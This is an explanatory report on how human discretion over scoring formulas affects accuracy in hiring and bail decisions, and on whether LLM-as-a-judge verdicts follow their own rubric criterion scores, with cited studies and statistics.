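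The interviewers did not notice anything wrong. On a four-point scale, they rated their agreement that the interview had given them valuable information at 3.31 after random answers, 3.12 after an ordinary conversation and 3.00 after truthful short answers. Their predictions were also no worse after random answers. The validities were 0.42 for random answers, 0.29 for ordinary conversation and 0.20 for truthful short answers, and the differences were not statistically significant.

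Most of the interviewers also predicted the grades of a second student whom they had not met, using only the background information and previous grades. Their predictions had a validity of 0.61 without an interview and 0.31 with one. Predicting that each interviewed student would repeat their previous average would have had a validity of 0.65.

Dana and colleagues attribute the loss to dilution, meaning that people rely less on good evidence when they also have irrelevant evidence. A long conversation gives interviewers many details that barely help predict grades, such as how confident the student sounds, and they find these hard to ignore. In the lens model, dilution would probably appear mainly as a lower G, because people shift weight from useful cues to worthless ones.

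They attribute the interviewers' confidence to sensemaking, the tendency to build a coherent story from almost any information. They describe a job candidate who thought she was five minutes early for a panel interview, while the panel thought she was 25 minutes late. She was relaxed, the interview went well, and she got the job. One interviewer was especially impressed by her composure after arriving so late. Nobody had asked a question that could test this impression, and the same calm could equally have made her seem arrogant.

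The second experiment found sensemaking again, but interviews did not make predictions less accurate. This time, 64 students watched recordings of interviews, half of which consisted entirely of random answers. Their predictions had a validity of 0.28 with an interview and 0.26 without, possibly because the interviewees' previous grades were less predictive this time, with a validity of 0.37, which left less useful evidence for an interview to dilute. When Dana and colleagues pooled the two experiments, predictions were still significantly less accurate with interviews. This is good evidence that an interview can make predictions worse, but much weaker evidence of how often that happens, because the pooled result draws on only 15 semester grades and on predictions by students, not professional recruiters.

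After watching, the students learned that the answers in half of the recordings were random, and they had to guess which kind they had seen. Of the 32 who had watched random answers, 19 thought the answers were genuine.

In a third experiment, 169 students read about the methods and ranked the types of interview by how much each would help them predict grades accurately. They knew they would have the previous grade average in every case, and that the answers in one type of interview would be random. Even so, 57% ranked the random interview above no interview.

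## What happens when managers may overrule a score, and what does this predict for AI judges?

Managers who often overrule a hiring test tend to make worse hires than managers who mostly follow it. The best evidence comes from low-skilled jobs, and it doesn't show that every exception is a mistake. Someone can improve on a formula only if they know something it leaves out and don't depart from it much further than that knowledge justifies.

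The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example in 1954. Suppose a formula uses the type of film and the weather to predict whether a person will go to the cinema today. If the person has just broken a leg, anyone who knows this will predict better than the formula. The damaged battery in the laptop example is similar.

Highhouse (2008), in *Stubborn Reliance on Intuition and Subjectivity in Employee Selection*, accepts that broken-leg cases exist but argues that people rely on them too much because they make compelling stories. He also reports a reviewer's point that these exceptions can be measured. If one kind keeps coming up, the employer can add it to the formula.

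### How good does an override have to be?

Suppose a judge gives an overall verdict on each of many cases, and a formula gives each case a score. Three correlations determine which predicts the outcome better:

- r_F is the validity of the formula score.
- ρ is the correlation between the verdicts and the formula scores. It is 1 for a judge who always follows the formula.
- r_U is the validity of the part of the verdict that the formula score does not explain. To find it, a researcher predicts the verdicts from the formula scores by regression, then correlates the leftovers with the outcome.

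With everything on a common scale, a verdict is ρ times the formula score plus √(1−ρ²) times the leftover part. The validity of the verdict is therefore

r_V = ρ·r_F + √(1−ρ²)·r_U

The verdict beats the formula if r_V is greater than r_F. Rearranging gives the break-even rule:

r_U > r_F·√((1−ρ)/(1+ρ))

For a formula with a validity of 0.50 and a judge whose verdicts correlate with it at 0.70, the bar is about 0.21.

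| Correlation of verdict with formula (ρ) | Share of verdict variance the formula doesn't explain | Bar for r_U if r_F = 0.50 | Bar for r_U if r_F = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 75% | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| 0.70 | 51% | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| 0.90 | 19% | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| 0.95 | 10% | 0.08 | 0.05 |

A bar of 0.21 means that the departures alone must predict the outcome about as well as a whole unstructured interview does (0.19 in the 2022 re-estimate). The bar is lower when the formula predicts poorly, so overriding a bad rubric is easier to justify.

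r_U resembles the extra insight, C, in the lens model. The difference is that r_U compares the judge with a stated formula, not with the judge's own usual weights. A judge who simply uses better weights than the formula can therefore have a high r_U without noticing any broken legs.

The rule also shows that a judge can lose the benefit of real insight by departing too far from the formula. A judge with an r_U of 0.21 and a ρ of 0.70 only breaks even, with a validity of 0.50. If the same judge shrank those departures until ρ was 0.92, validity would rise to 0.54, the highest possible with that r_U. With an r_U of 0.10, the highest possible validity is 0.51, at a ρ of 0.98, so a judge with only a little insight should stay close to the formula.

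Researchers rarely report r_U, but Highhouse gives it for the graduate admissions committee in Dawes's data. The committee's ratings had a validity of 0.19, against 0.25 for a model of those ratings. The part of the ratings that the model did not capture, including any broken legs the committee had spotted, correlated with the students' later success at only 0.01. These figures imply a ρ of about 0.73, which means r_U would have had to be about 0.10 for the committee to match the model.

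Highhouse also reports an early direct test by Sarbin (1943) at the University of Minnesota. Students' school rank and aptitude test score together predicted their academic achievement with a validity of 0.45. Adding counsellors' intuitive judgment to these two measures lowered the validity to 0.35.

### Hiring against the test

Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied how managers use a hiring score they may overrule (*Discretion in Hiring*, 2015). Their data come from 15 firms hiring for the same kind of low-skilled service work, similar to data entry or call centre jobs. At first, managers chose applicants based on interviews and CVs. The firms then introduced an online test covering technical skills, personality, cognitive skills and job scenarios. An algorithm turned the answers into a colour: green for the best prospects (48% of applicants), yellow for moderate ones (32%) and red for the worst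 (20%). The firms encouraged managers to consider the colour but did not require them to follow it.

The main outcome was how long recruits stayed. Turnover is expensive for these firms, because the median worker leaves after 99 days and spends several weeks of that time in paid training. Locations adopted the test at different times, so Hoffman and colleagues could compare recruits hired with and without it, adjusting for location and date. Testing lengthened tenure by 0.23 log points, or about 25%, even though managers were free to disregard the colours.

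After testing began, 445 managers made about 91,000 hires from 400,000 applicants. Hoffman and colleagues count an exception when a manager hires a yellow applicant over a green one, or a red applicant over a yellow or green one. They compare only applicants the same manager was considering at the same location in the same month.

The exception rate is the number of exceptions a manager made divided by the most they could have made. Suppose five green, three yellow and two red applicants compete for three jobs, and the manager hires two greens and a yellow. The manager passed over three greens for the yellow, which counts as three exceptions. The most the manager could have made is 19, by hiring both reds and a yellow, so the exception rate is 3/19, or 16%. The average across the firms' applicant pools was 22%.

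Recruits' tenure was about 6% shorter when their manager's exception rate was one standard deviation higher. That estimate compares managers at the same location and adjusts for the size and colour mix of their applicant pools. It implies that workers would stay about 15% longer at a firm whose managers were at the 10th percentile for exceptions than at one whose managers were at the 90th. Testing also helped less where exceptions were common. It lengthened tenure by 0.23 log points at a location with an average exception rate, but by only about 0.09 where the rate was one standard deviation higher.

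Well-informed managers and biased ones would both make many exceptions, so the exception rate alone isn't enough to tell them apart. But the managers who made more exceptions got worse hires. They should have got better ones if exceptions came mostly from good private information, so this result suggests that many exceptions came from bias or mistaken beliefs.

Applicants whom managers passed over for someone with a lower score, then hired in a later month, tended to stay longer than the person hired ahead of them. Hoffman and colleagues made this comparison to test whether the passed-over greens were unusually weak applicants and the managers could tell. Greens stayed about 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, though this estimate is noisy. The result is clearer for reds, with passed-over greens staying roughly 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them and passed-over yellows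 12% longer.

The researchers also found no sign that exceptions raised output per hour, a gain for which managers might have accepted shorter stays. The data included a measure of this output, such as calls handled, for about a quarter of hires.

### How far does the hiring result reach?

The data did not include job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green applicant declined would appear to have overruled the test. The pattern held in pools with at least as many green applicants as hires, where this is less likely, but declined offers could still account for some of the exceptions.

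Nobody assigned managers at random to make more or fewer exceptions, either. Managers who often overrule the test may be worse recruiters in other ways, such as by interviewing badly or putting good applicants off. The study also doesn't test the effect of banning exceptions altogether. Hoffman and colleagues warn that a ban could demoralise managers and would remove some valuable judgment along with the bad.

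The kind of work studied is probably the most important limit on applying these findings to AI judges. The recruits worked alone on one simple task, and the managers who hired them generally did not supervise them afterwards. Private knowledge may be worth more in skilled work. Hoffman and colleagues cite Li and Agha (2015), who found that expert reviewers' judgments of scientific proposals contained information about quality that CVs and other measures missed. An AI judge grading a legal memo is doing a task more like reviewing a proposal than choosing call centre staff.

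Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail decisions in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. An algorithm predicts whether a defendant will miss court or be arrested again before trial, and recommends release or detention. Bail judges can override it. Cases reach them more or less at random, which makes the comparison between decision-makers fairer, because differences between bail judges are unlikely to come from differences between defendants.

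Angelova and colleagues compared the results of each bail judge's decisions with what would have happened if the court had followed the algorithm and released the same share of defendants. They held the share constant because a lenient bail judge will see more misconduct simply because more defendants are free. Overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, or 15%. Ninety percent of the bail judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% chose their overrides no better than chance.

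The other 10% did better than the algorithm. They seem to have had useful information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they put more weight on defendants' mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the less accurate bail judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The less accurate judges also overreacted to dramatic events. After one defendant was arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, they became much more likely to detain low-risk defendants, with no detectable improvement in accuracy.

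Unlike in the hiring study, where managers who made more exceptions had worse results, accurate and inaccurate bail judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for similar-looking defendants. A low override rate is therefore not good evidence of skill, and nobody can identify the best judges without checking outcomes.

Other experts may also have good reasons to depart from standard advice. Finkelstein and colleagues (2022), cited by Angelova and colleagues, found that doctors and their close relatives are less likely than other people to follow medication guidelines, perhaps because they know more. But nobody has shown that departures like these succeed often enough to make unrestricted discretion a good default.

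### Why people keep the last word

Highhouse attributes employers' attachment to discretion to two beliefs. The first is that experience makes people good at judging character. The second is that nearly perfect prediction is possible, so any failure must come from a mistake in the assessment. Users of a formula with a validity of 0.50 can see that it leaves 75% of the variance in performance unexplained. An interviewer's intuition has no such number, so it is easier to be optimistic about it.

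People can hold these beliefs even when they know the research. In a survey of 206 human resources professionals that Highhouse describes, respondents agreed by more than three to one that tests are an effective way to evaluate candidates. By a similar margin, they agreed that employers learn more from an informal chat, and that they could "read between the lines" to tell whether someone was suitable.

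In another study, Highhouse and two colleagues asked retail managers to make hypothetical hiring decisions. The managers gave more weight to whichever quality an unstructured interview had assessed. They gave more weight to extraversion when the interview covered it and a written test covered mental ability, and did the reverse when the researchers swapped the methods.

Highhouse goes further and calls expertise in predicting behaviour a myth. That seems too strong, given the 10% of bail judges who beat the algorithm and the experts in lens model studies whose insight roughly made up for their inconsistency. But many more people believe they have this expertise than actually do.

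People also avoid formulas for practical reasons. Neumann, Niessen and colleagues (2022), in *Holistic and Mechanical Combination in Psychological Assessment*, surveyed 323 people, mostly in hiring, and held two focus groups with practitioners. Many participants mainly combined information holistically, usually in teams. Their most common reasons were that they had no formula available and that the people they answered to would not accept one. Some also thought a mixture of formula and judgment works best.

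Whether combining a formula with human judgment helps depends on which comes last. A person can adjust the formula's prediction, which leaves the final decision to judgment. Or the person can make a holistic judgment first and enter it into the formula as one more score with a fixed weight. The second method keeps any insight the person has while limiting the damage from relying too much on judgment, as the break-even arithmetic suggests.

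*The Autonomy-Validity Dilemma in Mechanical Judgment Procedures* (Neumann, Niessen and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people could keep some control without losing accuracy. In two studies, 150 and 192 students predicted university applicants' first-year grades from school grades, admission test scores and personal statements. They made some predictions holistically. For others, they either chose one set of weights for all applicants or adjusted a statistical model's predictions. The students also considered a version in which the model's predictions were final.

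The students were more willing to use methods that gave them some control than a model they could not change. *The Autonomy-validity Dilemma in Mechanical Prediction Procedures*, the journal article on the same experiments, reports that students generally predicted slightly better when they chose the weights or adjusted the model than when they judged fully holistically. Telling them how well each measure predicted grades improved their predictions slightly when they chose the weights, but not when they judged holistically or adjusted the model. The unadjusted model predicted better than the students in every condition.

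It may therefore be worth giving people a little control over a formula if they would otherwise refuse to use it. That argument doesn't apply to an AI judge, which will use a formula without being given any control over it. An AI judge has discretion only because a developer's instructions ask for an overall verdict, so that discretion is justified only if it makes the verdicts more accurate.

### Six predictions for AI judges

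The managers in the hiring study overruled colour ratings that came from someone else's test, and they couldn't change an applicant's rating from yellow to green. An AI judge gives the scores itself and can adjust them to fit its overall impression, so counting overrides will understate how much it relies on that impression.

An AI judge probably also has less private information than the managers, who had interviews and CVs as well as the colour rating. It usually bases both its criterion scores and its verdict on the same answer, so overriding the rubric can help only if the rubric omits something, measures it too crudely or gives it the wrong weight. These flaws do occur, but a detailed rubric should make them less common.

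If AI judges nevertheless behave like human interviewers and assessors, the following should hold.

1. Overall verdicts will depart from criterion scores, even when the judge has just written those scores down. Human consistency averaged 0.80 in the lens model studies, so a weighted sum explained roughly 64% of the variance in people's judgments. Schematic adherence in that region would make AI judges look quite human. A figure near 100% would count against the prediction, unless the judge had bent its scores.

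2. Criterion scores will blur together. An interviewer who builds a coherent story about a candidate will tend to see composure, competence and honesty as parts of it. Similarly, an AI judge that likes an answer's tone should give it higher marks for accuracy. A high correlation between the two scores is not enough to show this, since good answers are often both accurate and well written. Rewriting an answer in a different tone with the same facts, as with the laptop deadline, is a better test.

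3. Fluent reasons will accompany poor verdicts. The students who interviewed people giving random answers felt about as well informed as those who had real conversations. An AI judge writes plausible prose whether or not its verdict is right, so the quality of its explanation should be a poor guide to its accuracy. The prediction fails if independent readers can reliably pick out the wrong verdicts from the reasons alone.

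4. A formula applied to the judge's criterion scores will match the outcome better than the judge's own total. Equally weighted formulas beat people at predicting job performance, so even rough weights should do. The advantage should shrink if the criterion scores are already bent. It could disappear if the rubric misses much of what makes an answer good.

5. Side information will shift scores even when the answer stays the same. Interviewers who could see applicants' cognitive test scores seemed to predict worse than those who could not, and bail judges reacted to news about other defendants. For an AI judge, the equivalent might be the name of the model that wrote the answer, or another grader's opinion of it. A fresh call protects the judge from memories of earlier cases, but not from anything a developer puts in the prompt.

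6. Departures from the formula will lose accuracy on average. This is the prediction with the most direct support from the research on discretion, and also the one that depends most on the rubric. Departures should do the most harm when a detailed rubric already covers what matters, and may help when a short or generic one leaves out something serious, such as the damaged battery. To test it, researchers need an outcome that doesn't come from the judge, such as a verified answer or an expert's grade, and they need to measure whether r_U clears the bar.

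## Do an AI judge's overall verdicts follow from its own criterion scores?

An AI judge's overall verdicts often follow from its criterion scores, at least roughly. In one recent set of tests, criterion scores explained more than three quarters of the variance in AI judges' overall scores. In an earlier test, with weaker judges and a more complicated format, they explained as little as a tenth. Neither result shows whether the judges followed their rubrics, because a verdict can be predictable from the scores without following the stated rule.

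### What schematic adherence measures

Schematic adherence comes from the two regressions described earlier, which Feuer and colleagues fit to a large number of one judge's gradings. With five criteria, the weighted-sum regression is

verdict = b₀ + b₁s₁ + b₂s₂ + … + b₅s₅ + error

where each s is a criterion score and the regression chooses the b's that make the squared errors as small as possible. The share of variance it explains is

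R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared differences between the verdicts and their average)

The regression with squares and products can also describe a judge that, for example, gives weight to style only when an answer is correct. Schematic adherence is the higher of the two R² values.

The weighted sum's R² corresponds to the square of Rs, the consistency term in the lens model, but a lens model study uses facts from outside the judge, such as an applicant's test score, whereas schematic adherence uses the judge's own ratings. Suppose a judge fails to notice the wrong deadline in answer B, gives it 5 for accuracy and picks it as the winner. This verdict would count as an error in a regression on the answers' real accuracy, but not in one on the judge's ratings, because the high score went with a favourable verdict.

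Schematic adherence therefore tests only the last step, from scores to verdict. This is an easier test than the one people faced in the lens model studies, where a weighted sum explained roughly 64% of the variance in their judgments. An AI judge with 64% schematic adherence is probably less consistent than those people were.

### Five criteria and a verdict

Feuer and colleagues tested four judges on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult questions. The questions come from users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers. For each question, the judge compares a model's answer with a fixed baseline model's answer.

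In a single pass, the judge compared the two answers on five criteria, including correctness and style, considered the criteria's weights and gave an overall verdict. For each criterion and for the verdict, it chose one of five labels, from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Its instructions were to assess each criterion separately, ignore all other qualities and choose a tie when in doubt. The researchers converted the labels to scores from 1 to 5.

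| Judge | Explained by a weighted sum | Explained with squares and products added | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 70% | 74% | 26% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 52% | 55% | 45% |
| QwQ-32B, reasoning on | 46% | 48% | 52% |
| QwQ-32B, reasoning off | 37–38% | 39–40% | 60–61% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, reasoning on | 26% | 29% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, reasoning off | 7–10% | 10–13% | 87–90% |

Adding the squares and products of the criterion scores raised the explained variance by only two to four percentage points, so a slightly more complicated formula would not account for the weaker judges' verdicts. In both models that allowed reasoning to be switched on and off, turning it on made the verdicts follow the criterion scores more closely, but it still left more than half of the variance unexplained.

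These judges are old. OpenAI released two of them in 2024, and the other two date from early 2025. The worst performer, which *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* identifies as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B, is a small model trained on the outputs of the much larger DeepSeek-R1. The results are good evidence that a judge can write down five scores and then largely disregard them, but they don't show how often current judges do so.

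The prompt also gave no weights and asked the judge to choose them for each question. The judge therefore had no fixed rule to override, except when the criterion scores all pointed the same way and the verdict went against them. R² does not count those cases separately.

A judge that followed this prompt perfectly could still get a low R². Suppose there are only two criteria, accuracy and style, and their scores are equally spread and uncorrelated. The judge correctly bases its verdict on accuracy alone for half of the questions and on style alone for the other half. Every verdict then follows exactly from the scores, but the best single set of weights gives each criterion half the weight and explains only 50% of the variance in the verdicts.

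This defence is weaker if the criteria are highly correlated. Feuer and colleagues found rank correlations above 0.93 between most pairs of criteria, averaged over the four judges, which may be a sign of halo. In the two-criterion example, a correlation of 0.93 would raise R² from 50% to about 97%, because it hardly matters which of two nearly identical scores the judge uses. If the criteria were as highly correlated in single comparisons as in these averages, changing the weights from question to question could explain very little of the missing variance.

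Feuer and colleagues also had judges score some criteria in isolation. The absolute scores changed greatly, but the ranking of models stayed largely the same. They take this as a sign that asking for everything in one pass did not cause the problem. This is weak evidence, because a ranking of models can be stable even when the individual verdicts behind it are not.

### How the ranking hid the problem

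Arena-Hard Auto's leaderboard shows Elo-style ratings rather than single verdicts. Each model gets one number based on its wins and losses, as in chess. To calculate the ratings, the benchmark counts a strong preference three times as heavily as a weak one, then fits a statistical model in which the chance of winning depends only on the difference between two ratings.

After this conversion, a weighted sum of the criterion ratings explained 99.8% of the variance in the overall ratings. Anyone who looked only at the ranking would have thought the verdicts followed the criteria almost perfectly. Feuer and colleagues blame the rating system, which forces all the models onto a single scale even when the judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

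Ordinary averaging could produce much of the same effect. Suppose the differences between models make up 10% of the variance in GPT-4o-mini's verdicts, the criterion scores fully account for those differences, and the unexplained 26% varies randomly from question to question. Averaging over 500 questions would shrink that 26% to about 0.05% while leaving the 10% intact. A weighted sum of the criterion scores would then explain about 99.5% of the variance in the models' average verdicts.

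The ranking also seems to include only about a dozen models. The regression with squares and products has 21 coefficients, enough to fit almost any dozen ratings perfectly, so its R² of 100% isn't evidence that the ratings follow from the criterion scores.

Whether the hidden variance matters depends on its cause. Random errors mostly cancel out over 500 questions, so the ranking may be fine. If the judge consistently favors a quality that the rubric leaves out, models with that quality rise in the ranking, and the listed criteria can still seem to explain the averages if those models also score well on them. Random errors affect reinforcement learning more, because it typically compares a few answers to the same prompt.

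### Higher figures for single answers

Bhat and Varma, in *What makes the whole?* (2026), found a much closer match between overall scores and trait scores. They tested four models with three prompts on four datasets of summaries, dialogues and essays. The judges gave each text an overall score and separate trait scores. The trait scores explained between 75.5% and 93.4% of the variance in overall scores, compared with 64% for humans.

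Bhat and Varma don't conclude that the judges were combining their scores properly. They ranked the traits by how much each counted for the judges and for human raters, then compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. The results ranged from −0.07 to 0.20, so the rankings had little in common. Part of the mismatch may come from the method, since highly correlated traits make fitted weights unstable for both judges and people.

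They also deliberately made texts worse on one trait at a time. The judges did not reliably respond to these changes, even though their overall scores were easy to reconstruct from their trait scores. This result is harder to dismiss. An essay's organisation score can help predict its overall score without falling as it should when the organisation gets worse.

The form of the rubric accounted for 38.4% of the variation in how the judges' scores fitted together, and the choice of model for only 2.2%. *Judge Circuits* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar sensitivity to form, in which one model gives systematically different scores when it has to answer on a 1–5 scale instead of with true or false.

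Feuer and colleagues, by contrast, kept the rubric the same and found very large differences between judges. The two results are compatible if most models can handle a simple scoring sheet but some fail on a complicated one.

### Why the two studies disagree

Feuer and colleagues used pairs of answers, whereas Bhat and Varma mostly seem to have scored single texts. Comparing pairs makes the task harder in one respect. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* found widespread mismatches between single scores and direct choices, and *TrustJudge* (2025) traces such mismatches largely to coarse scores. For example, a judge might be torn between 4 and 5 for one answer and between 3 and 4 for another, but lean slightly towards 4 both times. Both answers then get a 4, although the judge has a clear reason to prefer the first.

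Verdicts can still be predictable when judges compare answers in pairs. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, asked 21 judges to choose between answers in about 50,000 pairs. In separate calls, the judges also decided which answer had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, warmth or factual accuracy. For the 19 judges in the main analysis, a weighted sum of each judge's attribute decisions correctly predicted 72% to 87% of its choices in data not used to fit the weights.

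DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B was one of these judges, and the weighted sum predicted 82% of its choices. If its verdicts had been as loosely tied to its ratings as Feuer and colleagues found, the weighted sum would have predicted only about 60% to 68%, according to a rough conversion that assumes normally distributed scores. The same model's verdicts therefore appeared to follow its ratings more closely in this study than in theirs.

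One plausible reason is that the single long prompt, with its five criteria, justifications and custom weights, was too much for a small model. Another is that the judge's verdicts depended on qualities that the 87 attributes include but the five criteria leave out. Only the second would mean that the judge put its own preferences above the rubric, and we can't tell from the two studies which explanation is right.

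Unreadable outputs account for only part of the unexplained variance. Feuer and colleagues recorded a tie whenever a program could not extract a label from the judge's reply, which happened for 13% to 17% of the DeepSeek model's criterion scores with reasoning off. If 17% of the verdicts had also been unreadable, R² would have fallen by only about a sixth, say from 60% to 50%. QwQ-32B shows this more clearly. With reasoning off, 5.2% of its scores were unreadable on one set of models and 0.8% on another, but about 60% of the variance was unexplained both times.

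A narrow range of scores can lower R², just as range restriction lowers the validity of interviews. Suppose criterion scores explain 85% of the variance when answers vary widely in quality. If the spread of quality halves and the random error stays the same, they explain only 59%. Narrow ranges are common. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that judges' ratings bunch together near the top of the scale. In one of the sets that Feuer and colleagues used, eight of the 12 models had only 8 billion parameters, and GPT-4, the baseline, probably beat them most of the time. But on that same set, R² was 74% for GPT-4o-mini and 10% for the DeepSeek model, so the choice of answers can't be the main cause of the gap.

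The remaining possible explanation is random noise. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, judges rated each answer ten times with some randomness switched on, and at least one in five ratings differed from the judge's most common rating. Judges vary even with randomness at its minimum. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* that seven judges repeated their scores between 64% and 98% of the time, depending on the judge and the benchmark.

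When the criterion scores and the verdict come from separate calls, noise limits how high R² can be. If only 80% of the variance in a judge's verdicts repeats from one run to the next, scores from another call can explain at most that 80%.

The ceiling does not apply in the same way to Feuer and colleagues' test, because their judges wrote the five scores before reaching the verdict. A judge that gave style a 5 by accident could still have based its verdict on that 5, and the regression would have found a perfect fit. Noise lowers R² here only if it enters after the scores, when the judge combines them. That is the same inconsistency that makes people worse than a formula, so it is part of the problem.

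The low figures probably reflect weak judges struggling with a demanding format, along with some legitimate changes of weight. Consistent with this, Pan and colleagues found that judges almost never misapplied a simple rule when they could reason and saw only the criterion results. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* treats the whole unexplained share as a measure of bias, which seems too strong because the prompt invited the judge to change the weights.

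### Predictable verdicts can still break the rule

A judge can override its criterion scores often even when R² is high. If a formula explains 93% of the variance in a judge's overall scores, the top of Bhat and Varma's range, and the scores are roughly normally distributed, the judge and the formula will rank two randomly chosen answers differently in about 9% of cases. At 76%, the bottom of the range, they will do so in about 16%. Most of these disagreements involve answers of similar quality, and those comparisons decide close contests.

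Those figures are for the formula that fits the judge best. A rubric's stated weights can't fit better and will usually fit worse, so the judge would disagree with them at least as often. This matters because judges weight criteria differently. Cao and colleagues found that fitted weights correlated at only 0.61 on average between judges, though each judge's own weights stayed stable when the researchers split the data in half. Gemma-3-27B, for example, gave more weight to empathy than to correctness, so it would consistently misjudge answers under a rubric that puts accuracy first.

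A high R² doesn't show that the judge used its own criterion scores. Cao and colleagues repeated their predictions, replacing each judge's own ratings with the majority view of all 19 judges on each attribute. The average success rate barely changed, from 82.2% to 82.0%. Since the two predict a judge's verdict about equally well, the verdict and the ratings may both reflect the same visible features of the answers. In this study, the judge reached its verdict without seeing its ratings, because each rating came from a separate call.

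Low values are just as ambiguous. The weights may change, or the rubric may not use a weighted sum. Some rubrics give an answer zero if it fails a single safety check, however good the rest is. If a judge applies this rule faithfully, a weighted sum will fit its verdicts badly, and adding squares and products of the scores may only partly improve the fit.

So the first of the six predictions holds in a weak form. AI judges' verdicts depart from their own criterion scores, sometimes by more than human judgments depart from the evidence, but R² alone can't show how many of those departures broke a rule.

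### Does the wording of the rubric change the grades?

Whether a judge's verdicts matched its criterion scores would matter little if it gave the same grades whatever the rubric said. *Evaluating the Evaluator* (Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues, 2024) compared three prompts on eight datasets with human ratings. The first prompt asked only for a rating of a text's quality from 1 to 5. The second added the name of a criterion, such as "logicality", and the third added a definition and a description of each score level.

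| Judge | Correlation with people: general quality | Criterion named | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Mistral | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.33 |

Naming the criterion helped most models, but the full rubric added almost nothing for the strongest one and made Phi-3 worse. The full rubric was more useful for unusual tasks, such as judging whether a story obeys common sense. These results measure agreement with human ratings, and a rubric can change many scores without improving that agreement.

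Reversing the rubric is a more direct test. In the HealthBench experiment described earlier, reversing a criterion usually failed to flip the verdict of the judge, Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* also reports that when the researchers kept the criterion but replaced an answer that met it with one that did not, the verdict changed as expected in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. A judge that misses such a change has a general problem with grading, so its failure to react to a reversed criterion is weak evidence about better judges.

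Kim and colleagues tried a gentler reversal on seven judges, including GPT-5.4. They kept every description but flipped the numbers, so that 1 meant excellent and 5 meant poor. They converted the resulting scores back to the normal scale and compared them with the originals. To allow for noise, they also measured how often each judge repeated its score when nothing had changed.

On a benchmark of news summaries, GPT-5.4 repeated its score 86% of the time with the ordinary scale and gave the equivalent score 82% of the time with the reversed one. A judge that ignored the descriptions and kept giving the same number would have matched only when that number was 3, so GPT-5.4 was clearly using the descriptions. Gemma-4-31B's agreement fell further, from 98% to 81%, and across five benchmarks the reversal reduced agreement in 34 of 35 combinations of judge and benchmark. The wording therefore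 largely determines the score, but judges still tend somewhat to treat high numbers as good.

The pull was usually weaker for criteria that a judge can check against a source, such as whether a summary's claims appear in the original article. It was stronger for coherence and relevance, which require a more general impression. GPT-5.4 was an exception because its largest drop was on the checkable criterion.

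Listing criteria in a prompt also changes verdicts, though not always as the developer intends. Cao and colleagues gave four judges a rubric of the six attributes that best predicted the preferred answers in each dataset. Agreement with those preferences rose by 1.2 to 3.0 percentage points, but Qwen3.5-4B's fitted weights moved away from the target even as its accuracy improved. For all four judges, the attribute ratings they had given without the rubric predicted the new verdicts about three points less well, which suggests that the rubric did more than reweight their existing views.

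Current AI judges may sometimes follow a rubric's wording more literally than people do. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that their scores came closest to those of human raters when a score level described something visible in the text. They agreed less when the level's meaning depended on conventions the raters shared, such as grading an essay against others by English learners. A judge that has never seen those other essays may apply the written standard faithfully and still give a different score from the raters.

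## Are the criterion scores separate judgments or one impression repeated?

The scores are partly separate judgments and partly one impression repeated. When an AI judge scores several criteria in one call, its general impression of the answer affects all the scores, though there is no good evidence that this happens more with AI judges than with trained human graders. In the one direct test, scoring each criterion in its own call roughly halved the effect. In another study, separate calls cost 1.2 to 1.8 times as much and did not make the scores more accurate overall.

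### Halo since 1920

The psychologist Edward Thorndike described halo in 1920, using ratings of American servicemen. *Procedures in employment psychology*, an early hiring manual, gives his figures for one judge who rated 137 aviation cadets. The judge's ratings of intelligence correlated at 0.58 with ratings of leadership, 0.64 with character and 0.51 with physique. Clever cadets may have been somewhat fitter, but probably not by enough to explain a correlation of 0.51. When eight judges rated the same men, their ratings of general ability as an officer correlated at 0.67 on average with their ratings of flying ability, a much more specialised skill.

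Later researchers agreed on what halo was but not on how to measure it. In *Rating the Ratings*, Saal, Downey and Lahey (1980) reviewed more than 20 articles and found four methods. Some researchers looked for high correlations between rating dimensions. Others ran a factor analysis and treated a single dominant factor as halo. Still others checked how little the scores a rater gave one person varied across dimensions, or looked for raters who scored particular people higher or lower overall than other raters did.

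The review also describes Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 distinction between strong and weak halo. In strong halo, which only an experiment can demonstrate, an overall impression changes a specific rating even though the rater has enough information to judge that quality on its own. In weak halo, the impression only affects how the rater interprets ambiguous evidence. In the laptop example, a judge shows strong halo if it can see the shop's returns policy and still gives answer B full marks for accuracy. It shows weak halo if it reads a vague sentence in B generously because the rest is pleasant.

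### Separating halo from real quality

Feuer and colleagues found correlations above 0.93 between criteria. These could come from a halo effect, real quality or both, because good answers tend to be good in several ways.

Suppose real quality accounts for 60% of the variance in a judge's scores on each criterion. Another 10% comes from a general impression unrelated to quality (the halo), and the remaining 30% is specific to the criterion. Scores on any two criteria will then correlate at 0.70. Without the halo they would still correlate at 0.67, so the halo barely changes the raw correlation.

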